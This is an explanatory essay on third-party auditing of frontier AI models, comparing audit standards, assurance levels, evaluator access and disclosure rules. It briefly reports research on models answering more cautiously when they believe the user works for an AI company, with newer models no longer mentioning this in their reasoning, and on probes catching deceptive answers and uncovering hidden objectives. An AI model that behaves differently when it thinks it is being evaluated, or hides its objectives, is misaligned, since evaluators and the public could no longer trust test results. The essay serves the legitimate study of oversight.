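> Share of time the tested version is in use, quarterly tests = 2 ÷ 13 ≈ 15%
>
> Share of time the tested version is in use, annual tests = 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 4%

The rest of the time, customers rely on the assumption that the changes did not matter. That may be true of most changes, but neither schedule shows which ones did matter.

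| Rule or standard | Is it compulsory? | What the assessor examines | When somebody checks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Yes, from 2028, for large developers | Compliance with the Act and the controls behind it | Every year |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but it is a way to comply with a binding law | A model's systemic risks | When the justification weakens, and generally every six months for the most capable models |
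| White House accord | No | Whether the company's controls work as intended | No stated interval |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | The company's AI management system | Surveillance audits, then renewal after three years |
| AIUC-1 | No | An AI agent and its safeguards | Technical tests every quarter |

### Assurance levels and findings that lapse

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would require auditors to state the audit's main limits in the report itself. Every report would follow a standard structure covering its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Some contributors work for organisations that stand to gain from more auditing, including AIUC and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

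The level of assurance tells the reader how much the auditor had to believe.

| Level | What a reader could infer | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relied heavily on the company's information and mainly assessed a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | The auditor saw more non-public information, relied less on the company's statements and looked at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
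| AAL-3 | The auditor took fewer assumptions for granted and examined more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor could rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears to be an AAL-1 audit, since it includes a table of OpenAI's unverified statements and the assumptions they supported. If the report had been labeled AAL-1, readers would have known this without studying the table. But the scale measures how much the auditor could verify, so an AAL-4 audit could still find that a model is dangerous.

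The auditor would examine four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues also want the audit to cover the whole company. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about everything around it. The BBA made this error with the cladding panel used at Grenfell, which it assessed without considering how builders would fix it to the wall.

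An audit with a wider scope requires access to people as well as files. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews, governance records and information about training and computing power in that access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is the same as giving them none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Few audit firms could assemble such a team, so a report should probably name the areas where its auditors lacked expertise.

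Brundage and colleagues propose that how long an audit finding stays valid should depend on what it covers. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals, and again after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor fast-changing ones, such as the system's configuration and its behaviour when customers connect to it. If a key assumption stopped holding, the finding that depended on it would lapse automatically.

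An auditor has to decide which changes to a system end a finding. If every fortnightly update did, the company in the earlier example would need 26 reviews a year, but if only a new model name did, the developer could avoid a review by keeping the old name. The auditor could write narrower conditions that a customer could check, such as "this finding lapses if the agent gains the ability to send money".

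### Minimum conditions and STREAM

The AI Evaluator Forum's standards cover the conditions evaluators work under, including their time, payment and other business with the developer. These standards help protect evaluators' judgement, but an evaluator who meets them all may still choose a poor test.

STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025, covers how developers report individual tests. It began with chemical and biological benchmarks and asks developers to report how a test relates to a real threat, how they scored it, how they tried to get the model's best performance, how people performed, and how the result affected their conclusion. It includes a three-page template, so a developer that has already done the work should not find the reporting very burdensome. But a developer could fill in the template perfectly for one biology test and have no test for hacking.

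Such a template could also include a line stating whom the model had reason to think it was talking to. In a recent experiment, Transluce varied who a model believed it was talking to while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the model believed the user worked for an AI company. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do.

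### One result under eight sets of rules

Suppose an outside evaluator gives Model M 200 questions about laboratory problems relevant to biological weapons. M answers 60 (30%) correctly, and human experts average 50%. The developer wants to say that M is too weak to help a beginner build a weapon. Model M and the statements below are invented.

| Rules | How a statement might read |
|---|---|
| White House accord | "An independent evaluator found that our biosecurity controls are operating as intended." |
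| Illinois audit | "The developer complied with the Act this year, and its internal controls for compliance worked." |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "The developer's AI management system meets the standard." |
| AIUC-1 | "The customer-service agent built on M met the standard and was last tested in March." |
| EU Code | "Independent evaluators tested M with its safeguards reduced. Our reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold if M could operate laboratory equipment." |
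| AI Evaluator Forum | "The evaluator had ten business days, no other significant business with the developer, and a fee that did not depend on the findings." |
| STREAM | "M scored 30% on 200 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 24–37%, using the tools listed. Experts averaged 50%. A score above 45% would have changed our conclusion." |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | "AAL-1. M scored below experts on these questions. We did not verify the developer's statement that it gave us its best tools. This finding lapses if M or its tools change materially." |

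The first three statements concern the company's conduct, so they could be exactly the same if M had answered 180 questions correctly, provided that the company ran its controls and procedures properly. The STREAM entry gives the most information about the test, while the audit statement gives more about what the evaluator took on trust. Someone deciding whether to rely on M would want both. None of the eight statements makes a low score on 200 questions proof that M cannot help a beginner.

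### The inventory of 21 instruments

A rule may also require a conclusion that nobody has the access to check. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, looked for this problem in 21 laws, bills and guidelines. Seventeen are from after 2019, from at least 13 jurisdictions. The other four are for comparison and include a vetoed Californian bill and the developers' voluntary frameworks.

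For each instrument, they judged what access an evaluator would need to produce the evidence that the rule relies on, and what access outside evaluators could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They ignored one-off arrangements. Their scale of access starts with a model's outputs, then adds documents, partial access to its internals, full access, and finally access backed by a state.

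An instrument is green if evaluators already have the access it needs, amber if secure sharing arrangements could provide it, and red if that access does not exist at scale. The paper discusses seven cases in detail.

| Instrument | Access that the evidence generally assumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Outputs and documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Outputs and documents | Red |
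| Singapore's AI Verify and related framework | Outputs | Green and amber |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Outputs and documents | Amber |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Outputs and documents | Amber |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | Outputs | Amber |
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | Outputs | Amber |

None of the seven is rated green throughout. Singapore does best because it breaks broad principles into specific tests and questions, many of which an evaluator can answer from a model's outputs. SB 53 does worst. It replaced SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required outside safety determinations. In Seth and Sankarapu's view, SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them.

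The ratings are hard to derive from the table. The EU and California have the same entry for access but different colours, and the OECD Recommendation is amber although evaluators can already see outputs. This seems to be because Seth and Sankarapu also judged the hardest claims under each instrument separately. Elsewhere in the paper, they place SB 53's claims about catastrophic abilities at the level of access to a model's internals.

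That judgement is open to challenge, because a law that requires a company to describe its risk assessment does not necessarily require proof that the model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish what satisfies the law from what an outsider could verify, and consider only the latter. A developer can therefore comply fully with an instrument they rate red. Their result is best read as a warning against treating legal compliance as proof of safety.

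They acknowledge that their coding involves judgement, that they only partly checked the legal texts, and that they have not proved that the gap is growing. They report that their overall result holds under plausible changes to the disputed ratings. They also accept that output tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias, and object mainly to using them for absence claims.

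One proposed remedy is to limit the weight that laws give to tests of outputs, and to add evidence from inside the model to existing voluntary evaluations. Evaluators might train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in the model's activations. They might also replace some activations with those from another run and see what changes, or compare the model before and after a stage of training.

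The evidence for these methods is promising. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only 100 in a million answers were deceptive, the probes would flag 95 to 99 of them along with about 10,000 honest answers, and someone would still have to sort them. In another study, teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data, so some of their advantage may have come from the data rather than the tools.

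Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are too immature to close the gap alone and that outside evaluators generally lack the access to use them. The EU Code could help with access if the companies that signed it provide activations, which are among its examples.

### Is disclosure enough?

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights nonprofit, thinks outside testing cannot change companies' behaviour on its own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote in September warns that companies may gain undue influence over the assessors. It also notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks, so they may miss harms to civil rights.

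The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on auditing AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. The audits compare how a tool treats applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a tool that rejects older or disabled people could pass. Publishing that scope would warn careful applicants but would not make hiring fairer.

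Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, has more confidence in better audits. She argues that the White House accord does not specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, independent review of their work, and reports that state their scope, limitations and important findings.

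Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if customers demanded accredited assessors. Her criticism of the accord is still correct, and Accenture's work at Anthropic shows that the question of conflicts is real. But her proposals would do little to stop a company from ignoring a clear, critical report.

Brundage and colleagues reject reliance on public disclosure for a different reason. Some details should remain confidential, and most readers could not interpret them anyway, so an expert has to examine them on the public's behalf. It therefore matters what can be redacted from the expert's published findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting embedded evaluators publish their findings, with redactions allowed for security, legal privilege and proprietary information, but not for unfavorable results. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor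 at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Developers have reasonable objections to detailed rules. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the six-monthly reports expected under the EU Code would divert safety researchers to redundant paperwork. It wanted updates when a model's risks changed significantly instead. It also argued that the access expected for outside evaluators went far beyond existing norms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly thinks the right mix of outside assessments depends on how close a model is to a dangerous threshold, how people will use it and what expertise the developer already has.

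Widening an audit's scope can also make its results less precise. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds many more sources of variation to the result. An evaluator with ten days might learn more from doing one narrow test well than from covering a compulsory list of 13 risks.

Cost is a particular problem for small companies. A full audit costing $2 million would take 0.4% of a developer's revenue if that revenue were $500 million, but 20% if it were $10 million. Desai worries that the cost could price small firms out, and the September paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors. The Illinois threshold avoids much of this problem, but a company with low revenue can still train a dangerous model.

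These objections are strong against rules that fix a minimum scope, a minimum number of days or a long list of documents, but weak against a duty to state what the assessor did. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5. A legal minimum of 20, in line with AEF-1, might have delayed the release or led Anthropic to skip the evaluation. A duty to disclose the ten days would have added no work for METR, which disclosed them anyway, and could have required Anthropic to repeat the limit beside its claim that external testing was "consistent with" its own conclusion.

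Disclosure works better when somebody has to act on it, as a bank does with an audit opinion. A public buyer could refuse a certificate that doesn't name the tested version, and an insurer could charge more for an agent whose last test is out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend using government purchasing and insurance to encourage audits. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress and supported by OpenAI, would place outside evaluators inside leading developers. Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question whether legislators will also require developers to fix what the evaluators find.
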